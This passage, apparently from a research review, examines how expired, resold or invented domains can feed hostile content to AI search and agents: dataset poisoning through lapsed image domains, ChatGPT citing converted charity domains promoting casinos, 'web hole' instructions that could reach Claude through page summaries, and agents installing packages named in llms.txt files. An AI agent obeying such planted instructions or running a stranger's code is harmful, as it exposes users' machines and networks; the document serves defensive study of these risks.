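Most of the priced purchases and most of the money went through GoDaddy, which auctions domains before they are deleted, so they keep their original creation dates. Many of Sable Squirrel's purchases would therefore be missing from Infoblox's daily count, even though the series calls them dropcatch domains.

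Registering a new domain and letting it age is cheaper than buying an old one. It costs little more than the registration fee, but it doesn't bring any links or an established name. Interisle notes that some criminals leave new domains unused for months because blocklist scoring systems rate young domains as less trustworthy. Some 2.3 million domains created in 2024 were added to blocklists only between June and December 2025, although Interisle doesn't say how many had been left idle on purpose.

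Of the expired domains bought by Sable Squirrel that Infoblox could trace from purchase to first use, 24% went live on the day of purchase and 94% within two weeks. A buyer working at this speed can have new content online long before anyone updates a list of approved sites or trains a model on data that reflects the change of owner. Sable Squirrel made about 12% of all its purchases in May 2026, shortly before the football World Cup.

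The operator can also afford to lose domains. Vietnamese authorities froze the main sites of a streaming network in February 2026, then charged 30 people and seized about $12 million in March. Infoblox thinks this is highly likely to be the same operation. New registrations nearly stopped for a month, but by April they had passed their earlier level. For a business that earns that much, $2,700 per domain is a modest expense, so the price does little to deter it.

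Late in 2025, Sable Squirrel also began using some of its streaming domains to control malware. Infoblox confirmed 405 such domains and linked more than 31,000 malware samples to the operation. An infected computer could receive commands from the same address that showed visitors a football site. Roughly 12% of the customer networks on Infoblox's cloud service looked up at least one of these domains. Nearly 70% of the affected customers had looked up one domain that the operator also used to track betting traffic. The operator apparently named that domain after its own ColaTV brand, so inherited reputation probably explains little of that exposure.

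Sable Squirrel shows that a buyer will pay thousands of dollars for a domain name with a good history, and someone who wanted to influence AI agents could buy from the same auctions. The operation is not itself a campaign against agents. The streaming sites are in Vietnamese and turn away visitors from most countries, and the system that leads viewers to the betting sites sends automated visitors to dead ends.

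### Traffic that outlasts the owner

For an earlier paper, *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (2022), Miramirkhani and colleagues re-registered 201 expired domains and recorded the traffic to them from August to December 2019. They mainly looked for names that had received at least a million lookups before expiry but that drop-catch services had ignored. The domains cost $1,464.64 in total, or about $7.29 each.

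Any server on the internet receives visits from bots, so the researchers also ran 52 servers without domain names and treated every address that contacted one as a bot. Their pages also contained hidden links that only a bot would follow. They looked for evidence of residual trust, such as requests for specific pages that had existed on the old site.

The domains received 651 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses. Among the addresses that made web requests, at least 51% showed signs of residual trust and 44% behaved like bots. Most of the signs of residual trust came from a few domains. One of these, a former tracker (a service that helps file-sharing programs find each other), drew about 2.5 million addresses. On more than 95% of the domains, bots made up over 95% of the visiting addresses.

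Even the traffic that showed residual trust came largely from software, including the file-sharing programs, phone apps and a tool that universities use to monitor their computer labs. The apps and the monitoring tool kept contacting their old domains throughout the four months, but leftover traffic to a former sports news site died away less than a month after re-registration. This is only one example, but it suggests that a site's readers may leave long before other sites remove their links to it.

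Heavy traffic did not indicate a good reputation either. About 21% of the 201 domains had been gambling sites, and another 16% had links to crime. Because the domains lacked the features drop-catch services usually look for, such as a short name, a place in popularity rankings or a history in search engines, So and colleagues could buy them for the ordinary registration fee. The gap between $7 and $2,700 suggests that auction buyers pay mainly for features that help people find a site, which are also the ones most likely to bring it to an agent's attention.

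EchoLoc found that traffic was similarly concentrated. About 80% of its newly found malicious domains received no more than about a hundred lookups, even counting lookups made before re-registration. The busiest received 2.25 million. It had once delivered scripts and style files to other websites, and many of those sites apparently still request them. Lookup counts don't measure visitors, because opening one web page can trigger lookups the user doesn't know about. The data also come from Infoblox's business customers, so they may miss scams aimed at people at home.

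The logs are even less informative about AI agents, because they don't show whether a person, a background program or an agent caused a lookup. When an agent uses a search tool run by its provider, the provider's servers usually retrieve the page, so the user's own network may not record a lookup. None of these studies tested whether an agent would cite a page on a re-registered domain or follow instructions planted there.

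## Case reports and live tests: lapsed and bought sites in AI search

Traffic logs show that a lapsed domain can keep some of its visitors, but not whether AI systems repeat what the new owner publishes there. The evidence on that comes mostly from case reports and small tests, many of them by companies that sell protection. In some of these, an AI system used a lapsed site that had a new owner, while others show only that it could have.

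### A precedent from training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), an early test of how lapsed domains can affect AI systems, examined ten large image collections that developers use to train models. Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, publishers of such datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses, with a caption or label for each image. Users then download the images from the original sites. If a site's domain has lapsed, whoever buys it can choose which image users download with the old caption or label.

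The researchers ranked the available domains by how many images each offered per dollar. They found that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. The table gives their minimum estimates for a budget of $1,000, with image counts calculated from the shares.

| Dataset | Released | Images on lapsed domains | Share that $1,000 buys | Images that $1,000 buys |
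|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | About 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | About 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | About 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | About 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | About 232,000 |

Older datasets generally had more dead domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its data. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, which gave some of the domains time to lapse.

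An attacker may need far less than these shares. On their own computers, the researchers replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images (0.00025%) and trained a model on the result. They picked images with suitable captions from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The model then misidentified the targeted pictures 60% of the time. A second version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

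People were also still downloading the datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged the requests for a year. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have altered. They also searched for signs of a real attack but found none. In CC-3M, only one domain with more than ten images had both changed hands and begun serving different pictures, and its buyer was a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement.

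The simple remedy for datasets is for the publisher to list a cryptographic hash with each address. The hash is a short fingerprint of the file that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets adopted some form of this check. It doesn't work for live search, because web pages are supposed to change and an agent has no approved version to compare them with.

### ChatGPT and the arts charity's domain

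In July 2025 James Brockbank, managing director of the search marketing agency Digitaloft, reported that ChatGPT was citing converted domains when it recommended online casinos and bookmakers.

When he asked for a no-deposit casino, one of the sources was a list on the former domain of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018. He confirmed the previous owner from the Internet Archive's copies of the site. About 9,100 other domains linked to the NVA domain, including those of the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg, and its Domain Rating, Ahrefs' measure of link authority, was 76 out of 100. The new page promoted casinos outside GamStop, a British scheme that stops problem gamblers from signing up to gambling sites. When recommending bookmakers, ChatGPT cited three more converted domains, which had belonged to a drug and alcohol charity, another charity and a bag retailer.

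Brockbank also found casino pages on sites that were still in use. ChatGPT's answer about the best place to play online slots cited a page on the website of a domestic violence lawyer in California. Her licence, recent client reviews and social media accounts suggested that she was still practising and that her domain had not lapsed. Similar pages appeared on the sites of a United Nations youth coalition and an American summer camp. The camp's page looked blank to visitors because its text was white on a white background, but software could still read it.

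He concluded that hackers had added these pages because they looked out of place. That is the most likely explanation, especially for the hidden text, but he doesn't report asking the sites' owners.

The Digitaloft report shows that ChatGPT cited at least seven pages of this kind. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Brockbank doesn't say how many questions he asked or how many ordinary sources the answers cited. He was also looking for manipulation in an industry known for it. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* describes the findings as personal testing and observations, not a comprehensive study. The findings date from mid-2025, and ChatGPT's models have changed several times since.

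Brockbank writes that there is no question that the NVA domain's authority got it cited, but other factors may also explain the citations. All the pages were dated the previous month, and he believes ChatGPT prefers recent sources. They also answered the question directly, and few reputable publishers may want to write about casinos that accept self-excluded gamblers. To isolate the effect of the old domain, he would have needed to put the same list on a domain with no inbound links and compare how often ChatGPT cited each.

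The operators may not have been targeting ChatGPT. Brockbank allows that they could have built the pages to collect links, which would mean they hoped to influence Google and also influenced ChatGPT, perhaps without trying. The page on the youth coalition's site fits this explanation because it named casinos without linking to them, and its only outbound link led to the former site of a country hotel, which now appears to cover casinos too.

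This makes the gambling sites in EchoLoc's results matter more than they seemed to, because people who ask an agent for a casino are the people the sites' owners bought the domains to reach.

### SEO farms on inherited names

An expired domain comes with links, but a working news site also comes with staff and regular readers. In *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands*, Waugh (2026) investigated one buyer of such sites, Clickout Media, for the trade publication Press Gazette. The company bought British sites about video games, football and women's sport. Former employees said hundreds of sites had received the same treatment.

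They said the sites changed gradually, with casino articles beginning to appear in the months after a purchase. Some writers kept covering their usual subject, which they believed was meant to preserve the site's reputation, while others had to write about gambling. The share of casino content then grew, and articles from invented AI "writers" replaced human work. One former owner had sold his sports site to a stranger with "little digital footprint" without knowing that Clickout was behind the offer.

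A conversion like this is hard to detect from outside. The domain's creation date stays the same, as in any sale of a live site. Checking whether a page suits the site's usual subject would also fail at first, since betting odds are not unusual on a football site.

The sums are far larger than the $2,700 or so that Sable Squirrel paid for an average expired domain. In a 2023 interview that Waugh quotes, a search specialist whom Press Gazette links to the company spoke of paying up to a few million dollars for a site. He said that casinos pay affiliates up to 35% of the losses of players sent by such sites. At that rate, $3 million in losses would earn an affiliate just over $1 million.

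Google catches some of these sites. Esports Insider and Videogamer seem to have vanished from its results in March 2026, and Google had penalised another Clickout site, Techopedia, in 2024. Waugh reports that Clickout typically abandons a site after a penalty. This practice fits the break-even calculation, but the publication loses its good name.

Charities' domains have also been used to promote online casinos, although Waugh doesn't say that Clickout was responsible. In March 2026, the website of the Charlie Gard Foundation, a British children's charity, listed casinos outside GamStop. The site of a road safety charity now redirects visitors to online casinos.

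The investigation covered Google's results and did not test AI answers, so it can't show whether an agent recommended a casino because of one of these sites, or whether the sites that Google removed remained visible to agents that use another search index. Brockbank's examples make such a recommendation plausible, since they involve the same kind of page and three of his converted domains also came from charities.

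The AutoBait network is less directly related to AI search. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*, published in March 2026, the advertising security firm DoubleVerify traced more than 200 sites to one group. Many were on domains that their legitimate owners had let lapse, and one was connected to a financial blogger who had died. The group had left its instructions to a language model exposed in the sites' code. The instructions called for slideshows that put the most shocking points first, with fear or anger in every paragraph and pictures that looked like casual phone snaps.

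The operators earned money by showing ads to people, and their articles often made little sense. Axios reports no effect on AI answers. A site that depends on banner views has little to gain from an agent that ignores ads.

DoubleVerify estimated that each article page cost less than $2.25 to produce. At that rate, filling a domain with 100 pages would cost under $225, which adds little to the price of an established name. Someone who wanted to write for agents instead of phone users could use the same method with different instructions.

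### Dead sites that search tools still return

In autumn 2026, the AIR Research Lab, part of the security company AIR, wrote about 2,000 queries that an agent might send during ordinary work and examined roughly 6,500 sites connected with the results. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* that 36 of the sites still appeared in search results although their domains were no longer registered. The lab calls such a gap a "web hole".

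That is about 0.6% of the sites. The share of queries affected could be higher or lower, depending on how often each dead site came up. The published examples involved programming help, such as a Python error message that a coding agent could easily search for in the middle of a job.

The Russian news report *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it"; Antipov, 2026) explains how an attack might work when the agent is Claude. When Claude opens a search result, a language model summarises the page before Claude sees it. If a new owner has filled the lapsed site with instructions for agents, some of them could remain in the summary and reach Claude as ordinary help text. A user who saw only the summary might never learn what the page contained.

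The 36 domains measure exposure. Nobody owned them at the time, so an agent that tried to open one would have got an error. For an attack to succeed, somebody has to register the name, and the search engine has to keep listing it after crawling the new content. The agent must then open the page, be misled by it and have permissions that let it do harm. An agent that can only summarise might give a distorted answer, whereas one with terminal access could run an attacker's code. Antipov notes that AIR offers no evidence of mass attacks through free domains.

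The least certain of these steps is whether the search engine would keep the listing. AIR's result shows that a listing can outlast a website, but not that it would keep its position once a new owner put up a page. Patrick Stox thinks Google drops the link signals of a site that goes offline, which suggests that the listing would sometimes lose its position. One could test this directly by registering a few of the domains, putting up harmless pages and tracking their rank.

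The count of 36 could also understate the problem because it includes only unregistered domains. Drop-catch services take the most attractive names, so the domains that are still free tend to be less attractive. The count also excludes any site in the sample that had already passed to a new owner, whose text could already be reaching agents.

AIR then ran a larger test in November, the WebSec Benchmark. Faisal (2026), in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, reports that the lab sent 4,719 coding queries, based on recorded sessions of agents fixing real software faults, to eight search services that developers connect to their agents. In 534 searches, the results included something already known to be malicious. That is about 1.4% of 37,752 searches if every query went to every service. The rates for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%.

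These results are closer to real attacks because the hostile pages existed and the search services returned them. One page, built to rank first for questions about a cryptocurrency project, led to a download with ties to known malware campaigns. But Faisal lists web holes as one of six patterns the lab found, alongside planted instructions and misspelt package names, and gives no separate count for them, so the 1.4% can't serve as a rate for re-registered domains. The figures are also hard to check because the lab hasn't published its queries or its scanner. It measured what the search services returned and didn't test what agents did with those results.

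### Unclaimed names on reputable sites

In one live test, agents acted on misleading information from sites that had not changed hands. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which guides AI agents through a website's contents. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. On 120 sites, or about 2%, the llms.txt file pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered.

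The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that did nothing except contact their server when run. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the first contact came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the packages included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

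This is much stronger evidence than a list of available domains, because machines inside real companies ran a stranger's code. But it doesn't give an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything. TechRadar also describes the bait as packages, and an agent may be more likely to install a package named in official documentation than to believe a web page.

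The test does show that checking for continuous ownership is an incomplete safeguard. The companies that earned the reputation still controlled their domains, which would have passed every check. The weak point was a name in their documentation that anyone could claim. Infoblox's case of the lapsed marketing service worked in much the same way, since major media sites were still loading the service's code years later.

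Criminals have already exploited names of this sort, although apparently to reach people. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports on domains that programmers had written into examples in place of real addresses. The company Manifold Security found them in 359,000 files on the code-sharing site GitHub and in 349 agent "skills", sets of instructions that teach an agent a task. These totals count files that mention the domains, not visits by agents. The domains used cloaking to send selected visitors to scams.

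### Addresses with no past

An agent can also reach a hostile domain that never had a reputation if the model generates the address itself. Search rank then doesn't matter, and the attacker only needs to own the domain that the model generates.

For Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, a 2025 test by a company that takes down phishing sites, researchers asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The questions were simple, such as a request for the login page from someone who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains:

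| Who held the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or a holder with a parked or empty site | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

The brands didn't control 34% of the 97 domains, though Netcraft's headline gives this as a share of the hostnames. Netcraft also suggests that one user in three could be sent to the wrong site, but the figure doesn't support that, because the table counts each domain once, however often the model gave it. Suppose a model answers 100 people, gives 90 of them the same correct address, and invents a different wrong one for each of the other ten. Ten of the 11 domains would be wrong, or 91%, but only 10% of the answers. Netcraft doesn't report how often each domain came up, so its test shows that these models sometimes invented login addresses, but not how often.

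Nobody was using the wrong domains for phishing at the time, and some of the 28 already had an owner. The real attack in the report involved Perplexity, an AI search engine. When asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, it put a fake page at the top and the real site further down. Netcraft presents this as AI bypassing signals such as domain authority. But the fake page was on Google's free website builder and had a google.com address, so the parent domain's reputation may have helped it. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

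Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did a much larger study in 2026. It put 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two small, cheap models released in 2025. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 0.61% were already known to be malicious and 37% led nowhere. The researchers call registering a domain that a model has invented "phantom squatting".

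The 37% doesn't reflect ordinary use, because Unit 42 designed its questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. For example, it asked for a dashboard that may not exist, for administering a postal marketplace's campaigns. It also excluded every reply that lacked an address or included a statement such as "I don't know". The two models differed considerably, with 45% of one's addresses leading nowhere, compared with 28% of the other's.

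The study's most quoted result, about 250,000 invented domains that anyone could register, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Of the 809,455 dead addresses, Unit 42 classes only 10.8%, or about 87,600, as having an unregistered main domain. It describes the others as made-up pages or subdomains on existing domains. But 87,600 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains. One of the study's examples is an invented subdomain whose main domain was also unregistered, so Unit 42 may have misclassified many such addresses. The true number of invented domains open to registration could be anywhere from tens of thousands to 250,000.

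Unit 42 then watched for registrations of the invented names. It describes six, with the organisations' names removed:

| Organisation impersonated | Time from the model's invention to registration | What the new site did |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Collected card, bank and identity details |
| National postal service | 51 days | Offered a malicious Android app |
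| Sports betting company | 45 days | Collected login details |
| Rival sports betting company | 40 days | Same template, registered within 18 minutes of the other betting site |
| European regional bank | 35 days | Not described |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months earlier | Collected companies' login details |

Criminals did register names that the models had invented, but they may not have got the idea from a model. The domain that imitated the bank in the Emirates dates from 1 April 2025, and one of the two models came out that June, so the attacker evidently thought of the name without that model. Several of the names add a word such as "login" or "business" to a brand, which any phisher could do. Unit 42 was also watching a very long list of names, and it doesn't say how many would be registered by chance.

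Unit 42's study doesn't trace any victim to a model's answer. Victims of the fake postal shop, for example, could have reached it through text messages. Unit 42 reasonably argues that the danger is greatest for agents that write an address and fetch it with no human in between, but it tested which addresses models produce, not what agents do when they open them.

Unit 42 argues that a newly registered domain will pass a filter that looks only for past abuse, because it is on no blocklist and has no bad record. It calls this a "zero-reputation bypass". In the two cases it describes in detail, the hostile site went up on the day of registration or within hours, so checking the domain's creation date would have exposed both. That check would have missed an established news site that Clickout had bought while it was still operating.

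## Audits of AI search: how well known the cited sites are

ChatGPT's citations of former charity domains show that AI search can use a site whose good reputation was earned by a previous owner. To study how far AI search favours well-regarded sites in general, researchers have run audits in which they send thousands of queries to AI search products and record the sites that the answers cite.

Most of these audits measure popularity, usually with the Tranco ranking, but popularity is a rough proxy for reputation. A small medical society's site may be reliable but have few visitors, while a popular platform carries posts by anyone. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. One summary named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that had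 not yet taken place. Only one of the several sources it cited made that claim, and that source was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. A popularity audit would count the post as a citation of one of the best-known sites on the web.

### How popular the cited sites are

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI systems in September 2025: AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that always searches and one that decides whether to. The 4,706 queries included real Bing searches, questions people had asked ChatGPT, and sets on politics, science, products and current trends.

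The sites in Google's results were slightly more popular than those the AI systems used. About 89% of Google's sites were in Tranco's top million, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. The share in the top 1,000 was 38% for Google, 34% for AI Overviews and 35% for the GPT-4o version with optional search.

The order is different by median rank, which was 1,124 for GPT-4o with optional search, 2,352 for Google and 5,647 for Sonar. GPT-4o's typical ranked site was therefore more popular than Google's, but the median leaves out the 19% of GPT-4o's sites that had no rank, and this version averaged less than one link per answer. On product queries, which would matter to a publisher of fake reviews, its median rank was no better than Google's.

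*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* covers more products, with 55,936 queries from mid-2025. The sites' median popularity rank (lower is more popular) was 713 for ChatGPT, 746 for Google, and over 3,800 for both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The study concludes that every AI product except ChatGPT tends to return less popular domains than traditional search. The medians fit that conclusion when the comparison is with Google. But Bing's median was 2,412, so the typical site cited by Perplexity (1,362) or Google's AI Mode (1,809) was more popular than Bing's.

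Grossman and colleagues found a larger difference in the first source each product lists. They ran 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025. Of these, 5,000 were real users' searches, and the rest covered shopping, debates, local services and factual questions. AI Overviews appeared for 65.6% of the queries. The comparison uses the 7,439 queries for which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash all returned sources.

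| Product | All sources: share from the 1,000 most popular domains | First source only: share from those domains |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| AI Overviews | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9% | 32.6% |

The order matters because an AI Overview shows three sources unless the user clicks for more. In a statistical model that controlled for each site's subject and other characteristics, both AI products were also significantly less likely than Google Search to cite popular sites and educational or government institutions. They were not significantly more likely to cite sites with known security threats.

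Some publishers have contributed to the gap themselves. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that appeared regularly in the other two products, including the BBC, Reuters, Nature and Consumer Reports. All of them block Google-Extended, which sites can do to keep their material out of Gemini's answers. When someone asks Gemini for the best washing machine, the answer has to come from the review sites that remain, so an impostor on an old domain would face less competition.

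The less popular sites that AI search cites are not necessarily much less credible. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues looked up the cited sources' ratings at Media Bias/Fact Check. The share rated medium or low in credibility was 10.6% for Google Search, 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini, and the share rated low was under 1% for each. However, Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only about half of the sources, and an obscure site with a new owner is probably more likely to be unrated.

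### How far the sources overlap with Google's

Two products can cite equally popular sites and still have few sources in common. Researchers usually measure the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of different sources in the lists combined. If Google and an AI product each return ten pages and three appear in both lists, there are 17 different pages, so the similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18.

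Those are the highest and lowest averages in the AI Overviews study. The similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and Google Search, 0.16 between Gemini and Google Search, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes all three. Random variation explains only part of the differences between products. Two runs of the same queries on the same product had a similarity of 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

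*Navigating the Shift*, a 2026 workshop paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues, compared the sites cited by four AI systems with Google's top ten results. It used 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the ten most reliable smartphones, and compared whole domains, not pages. The average similarity to Google's results was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. For more than half of the requests, GPT-4o cited no domain from Google's top ten.

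Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were outside Google's top ten for the same query, and 27% were outside the top 100. A hostile site may therefore reach a user through an AI answer even if that user would never have scrolled far enough to see it in Google's results.

Low overlap with Google is poor evidence that an AI search product ignores ranking or gives little weight to reputation. A page ranked 150th for the user's wording may rank first for the agent's rewritten query. Conventional search engines also disagree with each other. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using a measure similar to Jaccard that gives more weight to the top of the list. The score was 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google Search and AI Overviews in the main sample.

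### Third-party coverage and big brands

The type of site also differs. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, sorted cited domains into company-owned sites, social platforms and "earned" media, a marketing term for coverage by independent publications and review sites. They compared Google with a version of GPT-4o that searches the web, using requests for product rankings. In the United States, the share of earned media was:

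| Product type | Google | GPT-4o with search |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 52% | 92% |
| Cars | 45% | 82% |
| Software | 45% | 73% |

In these tests, social platforms supplied almost none of GPT-4o's citations but 11% to 15% of Google's results. The preference for earned media is weaker in some other products. On 300 questions about consumer electronics, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that earned media made up 65% of Claude's citations and 46% of Gemini's, compared with 41% of Google's results. The preference also depends on what the user wants. When people asked where to buy something, company-owned sites supplied 52% to 68% of the AI systems' citations.

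The label "earned" describes a type of site, and in both studies a language model assigned it, so a preference for "earned" sites doesn't show that the reviews cited are independent. A comparison site secretly owned by a casino's marketing partner would probably get the same label as an honest one. Companies such as Clickout buy former news and review sites, which are the type of site that AI search cites most when recommending products.

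Chen and Chen also tested for a preference for big brands by asking ChatGPT and Perplexity 50 questions about soft drinks. Major brands made up 56% of the names in ChatGPT's answers and 68% in Perplexity's. These shares are weak evidence of bias because many of the questions were about the most popular or best-selling drinks, and Coca-Cola is a correct answer to those.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) ran a better test with newer models in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar to 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty in Italy. They measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for its name on Google. Depending on the system, the most popular fifth of brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand.

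### Why famous brands appear beside obscure sites

In the soft-drinks test, Perplexity named more major brands than ChatGPT but spread its citations over more minor sites. This is possible because the brand an answer recommends and the site it cites are separate choices, and any site can write about a major brand such as Coca-Cola.

A model may choose which company to name before it searches. Suppose a user asks for travel insurance, and the model searches for reviews of a famous insurer it learned about in training. It finds a small comparison blog, then names the insurer and cites the blog. The insurer is in the answer because it is famous, but the blog only had to match the search query.

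Several results from Monaco and colleagues fit this account. The advantage of popular brands was almost the same with web search switched off, so much of it must come from the model's memory. In travel, GPT-5.5 included 45% of the most popular brands it mentioned in its first query, before seeing any web page, compared with 7% of the least popular ones. The difference was much smaller in insurance, at 8% and 1%. In 36.2% of the mentions the researchers could check, the brand's name appeared only on third-party pages. Search still matters, because answers based on similar queries named similar brands.

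Chen, Wang and colleagues report a more extreme case. When GPT-4o used search excerpts to rank well-known products or companies, an average of 16% of the names it ranked appeared in none of the excerpts, so those recommendations could not have come from the cited pages.

An attacker may therefore need a reputable domain more for some subjects than for others. If a false claim is about a famous bank, the attacker can rely on the model to search for the bank by name. But a page promoting an unknown accounting program has to be found through general queries, where it is likely to face stronger competition.

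The overall distribution of citations is also consistent with AI search citing both famous and obscure sites. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), 3,863 domains received at least 80% of 131,514 citations, and the remaining 17,170 domains averaged at most about 1.5 each. Wikipedia was the most cited domain both there and in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), with only about 4% of citations in each.

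### Links, age and the missing ownership data

Findings on link authority are also mixed. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, analyzed 129,000 domains and found that the number of other domains linking to a site was the best predictor of whether ChatGPT would cite it, according to Search Engine Journal. But Wellows' *Does domain authority matter for AI citations*, a vendor's study of millions of citations from March to June 2026, found that 55.5% of ChatGPT's citations went to sites scoring under 40 out of 100 for link authority. The median score was 35 for ChatGPT and 48 for Google's AI Mode.

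These findings are compatible because there are so many weak sites. If 100 strong sites each have a 10% chance of being cited and 10,000 weak sites each have a 0.2% chance, a strong site is 50 times as likely to be cited, but the weak sites get 20 citations on average and the strong sites only ten. A buyer could therefore improve the odds of being cited by using a well-linked domain, even though many sites are cited without one.

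Evidence on age comes from marketing companies. Khromova (2025), in *ChatGPT vs Perplexity vs Google vs Bing*, reports SE Ranking's test of 2,000 search terms in early 2025:

| Product | Average age of cited domains | Under 5 years old | Over 15 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 17 years | 7% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 17 years | 12% | 46% |
| Perplexity | 14 years | 9% | 42% |
| Bing Copilot | 12 years | 19% | 31% |

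NP Digital's *Does Website Age Influence ChatGPT Citations?* (2025) found a similar pattern across 1,000 prompts. Sites at least ten years old received 51.4% of the citations, and those no more than a year old received 2.1%. The generic domains registered in 2025 equal roughly a fifth of all domains in existence, but many new domains never become working websites, so the 2.1% doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT penalises new sites. NP Digital attributes the pattern to older sites' accumulated authority, but its figures can't separate the effect of authority from that of the larger amount of material older sites have had time to publish.

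An old site with a clean security record may still need a credibility check. *CRED-1* (2026) is a dataset of 2,672 domains for countering online misinformation. The median age of the domains that could be dated is 14 years. Google's Safe Browsing service, which looks for malware and deceptive pages, flagged only two of the 2,672.

No published audit appears to have traced the ownership history of the domains that AI search cites. The age figures don't show whether a domain has been sold, because its creation date can stay the same after a sale. The share of old domains in these tables that still belong to the people who built the sites' reputations is therefore unknown.

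### Changing products and uncertain causes

The exact figures also go out of date quickly. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found that only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift* tracked citations for 17 weeks and reports weekly turnover of 56% in AI Mode and 74% in ChatGPT, although most AI Mode answers kept a small core of domains.

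New models bring further changes. AI Overviews moved to Gemini 3 in January 2026, according to Ahrefs, a month after Grossman and colleagues collected their data. ChatGPT and Perplexity both began citing sites with stronger link scores in July 2026, according to Wellows. Findings from the same year can also conflict. GPT-4o cited almost no social platforms in Chen and Chen's tests, but Khromova found that nearly 19% of ChatGPT's links went to YouTube or Reddit. The researchers used different queries and product versions, and either could explain the gap.

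A more lasting limitation is that the audits don't show why a site was cited. Wikipedia could lead the lists because models recognise its name, because search engines rank it highly, or because it has an article on almost everything. Song and colleagues' tests with hidden source names suggest that recognition plays some part, but the audits can't show how large a part, because they changed neither the names nor the text of the pages they counted.

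## Experiments that change only the name of the source

Laboratory experiments can isolate the influence of a source's name, which the audits couldn't do. Researchers hold the text fixed, change the source attached to it, and measure how the model's choice changes. They might show a model two equally good reviews of accounting software, one credited to a well-known magazine and the other to an unknown blog, then swap the names and ask again. If the model picks the magazine's review both times, the name determined its choice. The researchers also have to swap the order of the reviews, because many models favour either the first or the second option because of its position.

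A domain sale resembles this swap because the buyer's text appears under a name that someone else made reputable. The experiments therefore come close to measuring what the buyer gains once a page has reached the agent's search results.

### The pull of a familiar name

Khan, Amani and colleagues applied the design to 12 models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, using news outlets, 50 journals and conferences, and 70 online shops. The models chose between news articles or paper abstracts that had the same content in different words, or between identical products from different shops.

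If names had no effect, every source would win half of its comparisons. The table shows the standard deviation of the sources' win rates, in percentage points. The standard deviation would be zero for a model with no preferences and about 29 for a model that always picked the higher source in a fixed ranking.

| Model | Comparing news outlets by name | Choosing news articles | Choosing papers | Choosing products |
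|---|---|---|---|---|
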